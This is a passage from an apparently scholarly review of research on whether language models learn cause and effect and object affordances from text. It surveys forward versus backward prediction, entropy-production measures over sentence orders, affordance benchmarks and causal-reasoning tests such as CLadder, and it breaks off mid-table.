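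Forward prediction did better than backward prediction in all eight languages of the main comparison (English, French, Greek, German, Turkish, Finnish, Vietnamese and Indonesian) and in three more that reviewers suggested. For networks of the same medium size, the gap ranged from 0.61 per cent in English to 2.4 per cent in French and Greek. Causes precede their effects whatever language people speak, so they can't easily explain why the gap is so much larger in French than in English. Grammar, or the kind of web page in each collection, probably accounts for much of that difference.

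### A direction without causes

Papadopoulos and colleagues explain the gap by computational difficulty. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard, even though the product determines them completely. The researchers trained networks on 100 million lines, each containing two primes below 100,000, the smaller one first, followed by their product. The table compares the networks' losses with the lowest possible ones:

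| | Forward, lowest possible | Forward, network | Backward, lowest possible | Backward, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Larger prime | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 |
| Total | about 17.6 | about 22 | about 17.6 | about 30 |

The forward network learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The backward network could not factorise, so the product barely helped it predict the larger prime. Once it had both the product and the larger prime, it found the smaller one almost perfectly, since that takes only division. The gap of about 8 between the two totals is far larger than any in natural language, even though the primes do not cause their product. A difference between forward and backward loss is therefore not by itself evidence of causality.

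The researchers also describe a milder difficulty. Suppose each text starts with a row of twenty 0s and 1s. A second row copies the first symbol, and then records whether each later symbol differs from the one before it. Going forwards, a network needs at most two symbols from the first row to predict each symbol in the second. Going backwards, it has to start with the last symbol of the first row, which depends on all twenty symbols in the second. In general, if a rule makes each symbol depend on only a few others, the reversed rule tends to make symbols depend on more. Papadopoulos and colleagues confirmed that networks learn the simpler rules more easily. They also found that forward networks adapted slightly better to small changes in a rule they had already learned.

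They suggest that human languages could acquire a direction in a similar way. A speaker can pass on a new expression only if listeners, who hear words in order, can learn it as a small change to what they already know. Languages would then tend to keep expressions that are easy to learn forwards, whether or not they are easy to learn in reverse. This fits Christiansen and Chater's view that languages adapt to the people who learn them. If the suggestion is right, the direction of text partly reflects how people listen, which would be a human influence on text but not inherited knowledge of physical causes. The researchers tested the idea only on artificial sequences.

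Causes could still contribute to the gap. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention structural causal models, in which each variable is calculated from earlier ones plus independent noise. The forward calculation may be simpler than any calculation in the other direction. If descriptions of falling and breaking have this property, networks may learn them more easily in causal order. Measuring the overall gap cannot separate this effect from the effects of grammar and other conventions.

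In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens, and their final losses were higher than those of matching forward models. The researchers attribute this gap to the "forward-causal structure" of language, which they say makes the words before a token more informative on average than the words after it. The chain rule excludes that explanation, because the average uncertainty over a whole text is the same in both directions. Earlier words may still be easier for networks of limited size to use.

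Their backward models also learned a good deal about events. Given a closing sentence about why Mike gave up his job to start a business, one model wrote a plausible account of his earlier career. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a description, the larger backward model scored 62 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for its forward counterpart. A model that reads backward therefore seems able to learn much of what text contains about how events fit together.

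Some texts are easier to predict backwards than forwards. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) links the difference to the quality of the writing and proposes forward loss minus backward loss as a quality score, so texts that are easier to predict backwards score higher. If causes were the main source of the gap between the two losses, it would be odd for better writing to reverse it.

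### A training objective that is blind to direction

Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues in *Reversal Invariance* that next-token training cannot teach a model the direction of language, because the objective treats a text and its reversal alike. The proof reverses both the text and the rule about which tokens the network may see. After some relabelling of tokens and positions, the loss is exactly the same.

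This equality holds because reversing both the text and the rule only renumbers the positions, so the network still predicts each word from the words that originally came before it. The proof does not show that a network can predict each word as easily from the words that originally came after it. Sahasrabudhe expects matched forward and backward training runs to be practically indistinguishable, but Papadopoulos and colleagues found small, consistent differences in their experiments.

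Sahasrabudhe recognises that text differs from its reversal even though the lowest possible loss is the same for both. In the language of three reports, "dropped, broke" has a probability of one half and "broke, dropped" has a probability of zero. One can measure this asymmetry by averaging how much more probable texts are than their reversals. Sahasrabudhe argues that standard training does not account for the asymmetry because the loss it minimises has the same lowest value in both directions.

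But an objective that favours neither direction can still produce a model that contains the asymmetry. A network that learned the three reports perfectly, by ordinary next-word prediction, would give "dropped, broke" a probability of one half and "broke, dropped" a probability of zero. Those probabilities contain the information about direction, whichever way the network read the text. The argument therefore does not refute the learnability claim, but it does show that any knowledge of direction has to come from the text or the design of the network, not from the objective.

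### Putting the sentences in reverse

*Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (Sagawa, 2026) measures this asymmetry in existing language models using entropy production, a quantity from physics that describes how irreversible a process is. A film of a glass shattering looks absurd when played backwards, while a film of a swinging pendulum looks normal. Sagawa defines entropy production for text as the log probability of the text minus the log probability of its reversal, both computed with the same forward model.

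Predicting a text backwards is different from comparing it with its reversal. Sagawa gives the example of a student whose mother gets angry if the student does not study. Guessing from the mother's anger that the student has not been studying is backward prediction, and it may be easy. In the reversal, the mother gets angry first and the student then fails to study, which is a different and less likely story. The chain rule does not make the two stories equally likely.

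Reversing every token mostly measures syntax. "Book a is this" is improbable whatever the sentence describes. Sagawa therefore also reversed the order of whole sentences while leaving each sentence intact. For a text with sentences A, B, C and D, the measure is:

log P(A B C D) − log P(D C B A)

Five language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each wrote 100 causal and 100 non-causal test texts, all four sentences long. In one causal text, a glass slips from someone's hand, falls, breaks and leaves a stain on the floor. In one non-causal text, a library lends an atlas, hosts a chess tournament, displays some photographs and receives a shelf. To keep the two kinds alike in form, the sentences in each text all start with the same noun phrase and use the simple past, with no pronouns or words such as "then" to link them.

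Sagawa evaluated the texts with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When the tokens were reversed, the results depended on which model had written the texts, and the causal texts had significantly lower values in three of the five sets. When the sentences were reversed, the causal texts tended to have higher values in all five sets, and the difference was significant in three. In the set with the largest difference, a randomly chosen causal text had a higher value than a randomly chosen non-causal one about 73 per cent of the time. With Qwen3-4B-Base, a much larger model, the difference was significant in all five sets.

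These models had learned from text that some sequences of events are more likely than their reversals, even when no linking words reveal the order. This supports the content claim and the learnability claim, but it does not bear on the origin claim, because any accurate record of accidents would show the same order. Sagawa notes that the measure mixes causal dependence with order in time and storytelling conventions.

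### All 24 orders, and a missing space

Four sentences have 24 possible orders, and comparing the written order with its reversal, D C B A, uses only two of them. *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* (Taguchi, 2026) calculates the measure for all 24, comparing each order with its own reversal, and then ranks the written order among them on a scale from 0 to 1.

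The written order might rank above the middle simply because a language model wrote the sentences in that order, regardless of causes. The non-causal texts show the size of this effect. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised the rank of the written order by 0.021. Causal order raised it by another 0.292, which was 93 per cent of the total rise. Across four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen, causal order's share ranged from 71 to 93 per cent.

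Taguchi also built two new sets of texts with a stricter definition of "causal". Before a model wrote each text, Taguchi specified either that each event would directly cause the next or that no event would affect another. Two models from other companies then read the sentences in random order and had to identify the same causal links. On the larger set, with 338 causal and 350 non-causal texts, causal order accounted for 64 to 100 per cent of the rise.

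On that set, the written order of a typical causal text ranked between seventh and tenth out of 24, depending on the model, so the models did not strongly favour the causal order. The share is high mainly because the written order of a typical non-causal text ranked close to the middle.

The result also depends on how spaces are handled when sentences are rearranged. Many language models include the space before a word in its token, so "The" at the start of a text is a different token from "The" after another sentence. If a text is split into tokens before its sentences are rearranged, the original opening sentence lacks a space in its new position, and the sentence that replaces it starts with an unwanted one. This error affects all 18 orders that do not begin with sentence A, but never the written order, which therefore gains an advantage in both causal and non-causal texts. With this error,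 the share due to causal order falls to between 0 and 21 per cent.

Sagawa had avoided the problem by adding a space at the start of every text. Taguchi's first version did not add one, and concluded that causal order explained little of the ranking. Taguchi has since withdrawn it. Rearranging the sentences before splitting them into tokens also restores the high shares, so the faulty tokens appear to have caused the low ones. Two tokens in a text of around 50 were enough to reverse the conclusion, which is a good reason to be careful with small differences in probability.

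Taguchi disputes Sagawa's physical interpretation of the measure. An entropy production should be zero for a reversible process, but nothing determines what value the sentence measure should have for a single text with no direction. Taguchi compared it with a measure that has a natural zero, using networks that can fill in hidden words in any order. Such a network can calculate a text's probability by revealing its words from left to right or from right to left, and the second measure is the difference between the two results. By the chain rule, this difference is zero if the network's predictions are consistent with each other. In two large networks, the difference barely separated causal from non-causal texts, while the sentence measure separated them clearly. Taguchi concludes that separating the texts is not evidence that the sentence measure is an entropy production. The sentence measure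 can still be useful for comparing two orders of the same sentences.

Language models wrote all the texts in both studies, and models also checked the causal links in Taguchi's new sets. These models may share biases with the models that evaluated the texts, such as favouring textbook chains of events, so the results may not hold for text written by people. Neither study included texts whose events have a usual order but don't cause one another, such as a diner ordering soup and then coffee. If the measure were as high for such texts as for the story of the glass, it would be detecting familiar sequences rather than causes, and language models are known to confuse the two.

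## What text says about objects and the actions they allow

Even a single event limits what can take part in it. A diner can order soup, for example, but not the reverse. People write about eating apples and climbing ladders, but hardly ever about eating ladders. Counting how often each noun appears as the subject or object of each verb therefore sorts objects by what people do with them.

An *affordance*, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is an action that an object allows a particular body to perform. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. Knowing what an object affords is practical causal knowledge, since knowing that a knife affords cutting includes knowing what it will do to a loaf of bread. Affordances are also a promising place to look for knowledge inherited from evolution, because animals were acting on objects long before language existed.

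### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested how much text reveals about who can do what. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in who acts on whom, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". A method passed if it scored the more plausible sentence higher. The swapped sentence described something impossible in half of the pairs considered here, and something merely unlikely, such as "The boy tutored the nanny", in the other half.

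The simplest method added two PMI scores, one for the verb with its subject and one for the verb with its object. Unlike plain co-occurrence counts, the counts behind these scores distinguish "cop" as the one who arrests from "cop" as the one arrested. A more complex method combined similar counts with static embeddings. The five language models learned only by predicting words in text, so they are good evidence for the learnability claim.

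| | Impossible events | Unlikely events |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT (30 billion parameters) | 97% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |
| Counts with embeddings | 90% | about chance |
| Verb–noun PMI | 66% | about chance |

The human score was perfect partly because the researchers dropped raters who did not clearly prefer the possible events. Even so, the models fell much further behind people on unlikely events than on impossible ones. Even the smallest models did well on the impossible events, while performance on the unlikely ones improved steadily with model size.

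Judging the two kinds of pair seems to require different knowledge. A model can reject the laptop as the buyer if it has learned that buyers are alive and laptops are not, a pattern that appears in text with many verbs. To reject the boy, it needs to know something about nannies. But Kauf and colleagues found that neither this difference between living and non-living things nor properties of the individual words fully explained the gap.

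Infants and other primates also pay special attention to living agents, so the models did best where inherited understanding is most plausible. But the models would also do best there if their training text contained more examples of living agents.

### What to do with a sword

Static embeddings can go from an object to its uses. Fulda, Ricks and colleagues (2017), in *What can you do with a rock?*, used the same kind of arithmetic that leads from "grape" to "vine". They started with 15 pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "sing" and "song", "ride" and "horse", and "open" and "door". For each pair they subtracted the noun's numbers from the verb's, and then they averaged the results:

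**a** = average of (**verb** − **noun**)

Adding **a** to a new noun's embedding gives a point, and the verbs nearest that point are the suggested uses. With embeddings made from Wikipedia, "sword" gave "vanquish", "duel", "unsheathe", "wield" and "summon". Counting the verbs that appear near "sword" in text gave "have", "make", "kill", "move" and "use", which would suit many other objects.

The method is worse at separating what people do with a thing from what the thing does. The verbs for "horse" included both "ride" and "gallop", and those for "king" included both "dethrone" and "abdicate". Words with two meanings caused worse errors. For "apple", the method returned "program", "release", "sync", "install" and "reboot", because Wikipedia contains more text about the company than about the fruit.

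Fulda and colleagues also wanted to find objects that a person could pick up or move. They drew a line from "tree" to "forest" and checked where each noun fell along it. Small, movable things tended to fall near the "tree" end. A line from "small" to "big" did not work for this, although a similar line that Grand and colleagues later used did recover the relative sizes of things of one kind, such as animals.

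The researchers tested the suggestions by giving them to a program learning to play 50 text adventure games, in which a player reads descriptions and types commands such as "open mailbox". A baseline program chose from the 1,000 most common verbs, while the embeddings cut the list to about 30 for each situation. When the embeddings helped choose both verbs and objects, the program's best result was 31 per cent of a game's maximum score, compared with 4 per cent for the baseline. It still scored nothing in most of the games. The results support the content claim, although the games' writers also expected players to try the actions people usually write about.

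### Sizes and weights that verbs imply

People rarely write that a house is bigger than the person who lives in it, but the sentence "Tyler entered his house" implies it. Forbes and Choi (2017), in *Verb Physics*, used such implications to compare objects by size, weight, strength, rigidity and speed. If x threw y, for example, x is probably larger and heavier than y, and y is moving faster.

They collected 813 patterns built on 100 common verbs, and 3,656 pairs of objects that appeared together in those patterns more often than expected by chance. Crowd workers judged what each pattern implied and how the objects in each pair compared. A program received a small share of these answers and had to infer the rest.

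The program linked a pattern to a pair of objects if the pattern and the pair often occurred together in text. For instance, it would link "x threw y" to "person" and "basketball". Each link made the program more likely to give the same answer for the pattern and the pair. If people are larger than basketballs, then throwers are probably larger than what they throw, and the inference also works in reverse. The program also linked similar verbs to each other and similar objects to each other.

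In a simplified case, a link with "larger" at one end gives the other end a weight of 0.7 for "larger", 0.1 for "about the same" and 0.2 for "smaller". Suppose the program assigns a probability of 1 to x being larger than y in both "x threw y" and "x carried y", and that a person and a basketball appear in text as x and y in both patterns. Multiplying the weights from the two verbs gives 0.49, 0.01 and 0.04. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.91, 0.02 and 0.07, so the second verb raises the probability that the person is larger from 70 to about 91 per cent.

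The table shows each method's accuracy on unseen items. Each trained method was trained on the answers to 5 per cent of the items of the kind it predicted.

| | What verb patterns imply | How objects compare |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 44% | 51% |
| Static embeddings alone | 66% | 66% |
| Linked program, with 5% of the answers of the other kind | 65% | 66% |
| Linked program, with 20% of the answers of the other kind | 75% | 70% |

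The links helped only when the program had more human answers to work from. It could then use answers about objects to infer more about verbs, and vice versa. Text therefore contains a consistent connection between what verbs imply and the objects that people mention with them. But people had to supply the starting point, just as someone had to say which way was north on the map made from newspapers.

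Some of the program's errors come from verbs that fit several physical situations. Someone who catches a baseball is slower than the ball, but a fielder who catches a runner may be faster than the runner. A jar that stops a fly is heavier than the fly, but the brake pedal that stops a car is much lighter than the car. Figurative language also causes errors, because a government can contain a revolution without being physically larger than it.

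### Uses that nobody has described

A learner could know that towels dry feet only because people often say so. Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, therefore asked about uses that writers have probably never described. In one of their 18 scenarios, Erik wades barefoot in a lake and then dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. In another, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with leaves, water or clothes.

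The psychologists chose the objects so that latent semantic analysis, the method behind the newspaper maps, could not separate sensible improvisations from senseless ones. The average similarity between the key word, such as "pillow", and the words that varied was 0.06 for both kinds of improvisation and 0.25 for the more usual choice. Twenty-four students then rated how much sense each sentence made, from 1 to 7. The sensible improvisations averaged between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on which of two rating tasks came first, and the senseless ones between 1.2 and 1.3.

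Glenberg and Robertson explain this with a theory that cognition evolved to coordinate effective action. In this theory, a reader connects the words to real objects or to memories of perceiving them, works out what actions those objects allow, and checks whether the actions fit together. The sentence about Erik drying his feet with his glasses would make sense if he had been wearing giant glasses carved from sponge, because the same word would then refer to an object that can dry feet.

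Glenberg and Robertson say that they invented uses they themselves had rarely or never experienced, and that nobody asked for a word associated with "pillow" would say "leaves". The students are therefore unlikely to have remembered the particular uses, but they could have combined familiar facts, such as that leaves are soft or that newspapers can keep out the wind. They could have learned those facts by touch or from other people.

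The experimenters also picked items on which latent semantic analysis would fail, so its failure shows only that a simple measure of word association does not explain people's judgements, not that the information is missing from text.

In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on the same 18 scenarios with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. Two of their six measures compared BERT's activations for different parts of a scenario. The other four used *surprisal*, another name for the loss on a word, which is higher when the model gives the word a lower probability.

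Only GPT-3 distinguished the shirt from the glasses. Its surprisal was significantly higher for the objects that made no sense, whether the researchers measured the object's name alone (p = 0.003) or together with the rest of the sentence (p = 0.010). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while BERT had 340 million parameters and was trained on 3.3 billion words. Since GPT-3 was trained only on text, its success is evidence that text contains at least some information about improvised uses of objects.

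GPT-3 captured only part of what people noticed, however. The researchers collected new ratings from 123 students, each of whom saw one version of every scenario. GPT-3's best measure explained 13 per cent of the variation in ratings of the sensible and senseless improvisations. Whether a sentence was meant to be sensible explained 34 per cent, and it still improved the predictions after the researchers accounted for GPT-3's surprisal.

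Part of this gap may arise because surprisal reflects how likely someone is to write a sentence, while the students judged whether the action made sense. Jones and colleagues also consider other explanations, including too little training or the lack of a body, innate concepts or the ability to deliberate. They describe an earlier study that reproduced the human pattern by combining word statistics with people's ratings of how objects look and feel. The missing information may therefore be perceptual, at least for the older methods.

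### Swimming caps, wigs and hidden objects

In 2023, Yiu and colleagues tested how well adults, children and language models could choose an improvised tool. One question was whether to use a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. Adults chose well on 96 per cent of such questions, children on 85 per cent, GPT-4 on 76 per cent and GPT-3.5 on 59 per cent.

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new questions of this kind, each with four options. Two of the wrong options were things people associate with the missing tool, so a model that relied on association would tend to choose them. For carrying water without a glass, for example, the options included a plate, a fork and the correct answer, a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 got this right in 10 per cent of its attempts. In one answer it rejected the cap because its purpose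 is to keep water out, although the same property lets it hold water in. GPT-4o, a newer model, was right every time, and it also answered that a wig could sweep a floor.

Across all 20 questions, GPT-4o scored 85 per cent when told to evaluate each object before choosing, almost the same as the 100 people in the study. When it had to answer immediately, it scored at least 12 points lower than the people did. In a second experiment with nine options instead of four, people scored 79 per cent and GPT-4o scored 71 per cent.

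The two GPT models still had difficulty with the question of how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. Four out of five people chose a ruler, but the models usually chose a peeler, on the grounds that the ruler was not sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may take experience of handling such things to know that a thin, hard edge will go through a cucumber. That is plausible, but it rests on one question out of 20.

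The gap on improvised tools has therefore narrowed greatly, and in one setting it closed. GPT-4o also learned from images, so this does not show that text was enough. Images do not guarantee success either, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 75 to 47 per cent when the options appeared as pictures.

Models have done worse on objects in ordinary sentences. *TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 2,368 pairs of a sentence and an object mentioned in it. For each pair, the models had to judge which of 15 actions a person could perform on the object. The sentence matters because, for instance, an apple in a tree can roll but an apple logo cannot. The models, which included ChatGPT and Llama-3, were right less than 55 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for three people without special training. They had particular trouble with uncommon affordances.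 Models that accept images did only slightly better when given a picture with the sentence.

Even people found some of the questions hard to settle. Annotators asked whether "throw" applies to kittens, which a person could physically throw, and whether "watch" applies to anything visible. A wrong answer might therefore reflect a different idea of what counts as a use rather than ignorance of the object.

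*AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test that withholds the object's name. A model is given eight possible uses and up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find out which use fits the object. The questions can cover the object's material, shape, size and surface, but not what it is. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 46 per cent of games, while five people averaged 64 per cent on a sample of the games.

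When the researchers named the object, the models chose the right use 55 to 76 per cent of the time, far more often than in the same games with the name hidden. Much of the models' information about affordances is apparently linked to objects' names. But recognising an object and recalling its use cannot explain all their successes in the game. Four models could name the hidden object in fewer than one in ten of the games they had won. In a further 30 games, the researchers changed an object's properties, for instance by making a blade soft and flexible, and the same four models rarely chose its usual function.

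Uses that depend on one property were the easiest. The models found "conducts heat" 55 per cent of the time but "sinks in water" only 4 per cent, because sinking depends on the material, whether the object is hollow and whether it soaks up water. Their questions also stopped being useful after about the fifth turn, so the scores partly measure question planning.

Three text-only models in the comparison (Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-14B and Qwen3-14B) scored between 18 and 27 per cent, about the same as a fixed list of 20 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had trained on images but is also a much stronger model in general, so the comparison does not show how much the images helped. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both date from 2025, and developers have released considerably stronger models since.

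### Mops, pencils and whistles

A learner could match objects to uses without representing why the objects work. Psychologists have proposed that people's idea of an artefact, such as a mop, is a small causal model. In this model, the maker's purpose influences the object's physical structure, the user's goal influences the user's action, and structure and action together determine the result. So a bundle of cloth on a stick, pressed against a spill, should soak it up whatever its maker intended.

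In 2004, Chaigneau and colleagues tested this theory with stories about a mop, a pencil and a whistle. In the basic mop story, Jane ties thick cloth to a four-foot stick for wiping up water, and John later uses it on a spill. Each altered version spoils one part, for example by replacing the cloth with plastic bags. People rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the object had probably done its job, whether the story illustrated the function of a mop, and whether "mop" was the right name for the object.

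Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, gave the same stories to two language models. The table shows how far each change lowered the rating for whether the object had done its job, averaged over the three objects:

| What the story spoiled | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the object was made | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| The user's goal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
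| The user's action | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| The object's structure | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-4's answers followed the causal model closely. Like people's ratings, its ratings barely depended on the object's origin or the user's goal once the story specified the structure and the action. GPT-3 lowered its rating more when the story gave the object a flawed origin than when it gave the object a flawed structure, which makes no causal sense. Across all three questions, GPT-4's results correlated with people's at 0.92, compared with 0.67 for GPT-3's. GPT-3 came closer when it could answer yes or no instead of using the scale, but it still got the relative importance of the causes wrong in two of six comparisons.

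Whether people and GPT-4 called something a mop depended most on its structure, whereas GPT-3's answers depended most on the action. A follow-up paper, *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs* (Musker and Pavlick, 2024), added Falcon-40B and found no clear evidence of the causal model in it either.

These results give some support to the idea that models can learn this knowledge from text, but they don't settle the question. GPT-3 and Falcon-40B failed after training on text alone, while GPT-4 was also trained on images and human feedback and had much more training overall. Chaigneau's study was also nearly 20 years old when researchers tested GPT-4, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of it. Musker and Pavlick hesitate to conclude that a model that answers like people also thinks like them.

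### Inherited knowledge or frequent description

People have made objects like mops and pencils for far too short a time to have evolved an understanding of them, and children learn what they are for by watching, trying and listening. The simplest explanation of how these uses got into text is that people often write about them. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives this as the main reason that language models contain information about affordances. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What can language models tell us about human cognition*, make a similar point about word statistics in general.

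For "apple", Wikipedia's statistics gave Fulda and colleagues "install", "sync" and "reboot" as readily as they gave "wield" for a sword. This was a failure for their purposes, but these are sensible things to do with an Apple product. Knowledge of software is only a few decades old, so inherited knowledge could have shaped these statistics only through structure borrowed from older domains. Some of it is borrowed, since people "open" files and "drag" them into "folders", but rebooting has no counterpart in what our ancestors did.

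Evolution is more plausibly responsible for the point of view from which text describes objects. "Grasp", "throw", "lift" and "enter" all describe an object in relation to the body that acts on it, and in most text that body is human. A pebble counts as something to pick up and a boulder as something to climb because human hands and arms have a certain size and strength. Verbs suited to an elephant's body would divide the same stones differently. Like the dense touch receptors in the hands and tongue, this is an inherited influence on text, but it comes from the human body rather than from inherited beliefs about stones.

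Frequent description is less able to explain knowledge of improvised tools, because writers have presumably said little about carrying water in swimming caps. Solving that problem requires a more general principle, such as that a flexible, waterproof sheet can form a container. People might have inherited part of that understanding or learned it from years of handling cups, bags and raincoats. Writers describe all of those things, so a model could also piece the principle together from many ordinary descriptions. The success of both adults and GPT-4o with the swimming cap is consistent with either origin.

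## Tests of whether models learn cause and effect from text

When a model correctly answers a question about cause and effect, it may have inferred the answer or repeated it from its training text. The same uncertainty arises when a model suggests carrying water in a swimming cap, because it may have combined several facts about materials or repeated a tip from a camping website. "Smoking causes cancer" appears in so many documents that a model can repeat it without inferring anything. Inferring a cause means reaching a conclusion that no document states. For example, someone might read in one report that children fell ill after a flood, and in another that families who boiled their water stayed well, and conclude that the flood had contaminated the wells.

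Even if a model only repeats causal statements from its training text, that is enough to support the content claim, because the statements must be in the text for the model to repeat them. It supports the learnability claim much less, because such a model would miss every causal relation that writers never state.

The best current models are poor evidence about what text alone can teach. Many of them also learn from images and human feedback, and their training includes computer code and exercises with worked solutions, which are unlike ordinary writing about events. It may also include the tests used to evaluate them. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, produced text in the style of a well-known causal reasoning test without being asked.

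### Causal parrots

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models several kinds of causal problem, such as working out which variables affect which and judging what would have happened if an event had not occurred. GPT-4 did better than all existing methods, according to *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024).

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are reciting causal facts from their training data. A scientist can discover that air gets colder with altitude by taking measurements on many mountains, whereas a language model can get this fact from Wikipedia.

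They illustrate this with the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person. Suppose that half of all countries are rich, and that each rich country has independent even chances of eating a lot of chocolate and of having many laureates. Poor countries eat little chocolate and have few laureates. Then half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the share of countries with many laureates at a quarter. Figures for chocolate and prizes alone cannot show this, because observation generally does not reveal the effect of an intervention. But a learner that has read that wealth explains both can predict the effect correctly without an experiment.

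Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever models get causal questions right, this is how they do it. Proving it would require tracing the relevant facts in the training data and showing that reciting them is the best way to reduce the training loss, which they consider infeasible or nearly so. They therefore tested only how often models answer correctly. On 36 questions about everyday physics, GPT-3 gave plausible answers to 61 per cent, while two other models of the time, OPT and Luminous, did so for 19 per cent and 11 per cent respectively. GPT-4 reached 92 per cent, but it may have seen the questions, because an earlier version of the study was already online when OpenAI trained it.

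The models also had to say, for example, whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3's score rose from 45 to 100 per cent when the prompt included worked examples, though the model may just have copied their pattern. In some versions, the examples led OPT and Luminous to give the same answer to every question, and always answering "yes" scored 75 per cent.

The parrot argument, that models only repeat causal facts stated in their training text, is compatible with the claim that text contains causal knowledge, because it assumes those facts are in the text. It challenges the idea that a model can learn more about cause and effect from text than writers explicitly state.

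### High scores on a generated test

Researchers can prevent models from memorising the answers by having a program write new questions for each test. Zhijing Jin and colleagues did this in CLadder, released in 2023. Each question describes which variables affect which, gives some probabilities and asks for a yes-or-no answer. The questions cover what people observed, what would follow from an intervention, and what would have happened if something had been different. GPT-4 scored 62 per cent in the original study, and the latest models often score above 90 per cent.

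Clarke and colleagues found that the program's questions contain clues to their answers. Many questions about interventions give the probability of an outcome first without the treatment and then with it. Comparing the two numbers, and checking whether the question is about an increase or a decrease, nearly always gives the right answer, regardless of the causal relationships described. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, averaged 87 per cent accuracy after training on surface features of the questions. Training on 16,000 examples raised the accuracy of four language models from between 52 and 64 per cent to above 94 per cent.

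The researchers then deleted information that a causal reasoner would need. Removing the background conditions, the description of which variables affect which, or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed probabilities essential to the calculation, the models should have scored no better than chance, but they scored 11 to 21 points above it. On CounterBench, a separate test that uses abstract variable names, leading models scored between 49 and 52 per cent, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79 per cent.

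Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned the program's patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. This is plausible, but they infer it from the scores and how widely the data has spread. A model could also beat chance on an incomplete question by using what it knows about vaccines or smoking. If a simple classifier can reach 79 per cent on CounterBench, the format may have hindered the leading models, in addition to any weakness in causal reasoning.

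Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, measured how much the familiar words help. They replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2 and left the probabilities and the causal structure as they were. The table shows the average accuracy of five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters:

| CLadder questions about | Everyday words | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| What people observed | 50.8% | 51.2% |
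| The effect of an intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| What would have happened otherwise | 56.0% | 53.4% |

Nine larger models lost almost as much on questions about interventions, an average of 6.7 points. The smaller models lost the most on topics for which they had probably learned strong associations, with drops of 21 points for stories about vaccines and 12 for stories about smoking. Placeholders made almost no difference when the original questions already used made-up words. The models had to answer without first working through the problem, which probably helps explain why these scores are so much lower than the recent scores above 90 per cent.

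Yu and Zhou also found drops of 18 and 30 points for the larger models on two tests of everyday causes and counterfactuals. These drops are weaker evidence about reasoning, because replacing every noun removes information anyone would need to answer. A person told that X1 fell on X2 could not say whether X2 broke.

*Caliper* suggests that much of the models' causal knowledge is attached to particular words, as one would expect if they had learned it from text about smoking and vaccines. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) argues that models also use variational induction, comparing cases to find out which differences change the result. It argues that if the training texts are well chosen, the structure models find this way corresponds to causal relations in the world. To test whether models can learn this way, researchers need to know exactly which texts about the events in question a model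 was trained on.

### Invented events

Joshi and colleagues invented 100 events with names such as "event84". A program determined which events caused which, then generated 40,000 short passages for each of three kinds of information: which event came first, whether two events happened in the same place, and whether one would have happened without the other. No passage stated that one event caused another. The researchers further trained Llama-2 models on 36,000 of the passages, then checked which causal statements the models assigned the highest probability to.

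In the first experiment, the training sentences always named the events in the same order. One version used sentences such as "event1 preceded event2", and the other used sentences such as "event2 followed event1", which mean the same thing. The model then had to choose whether the earlier event caused the later one, the later one caused the earlier, or neither caused the other. In every test pair, the earlier event was the cause. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, chose correctly this often:

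| Training sentences | Tested with "event1 causes event2" | Tested with "event2 is caused by event1" |
|---|---|---|
| "event1 preceded event2" | 93% | 2% |
| "event2 followed event1" | 0% | 100% |

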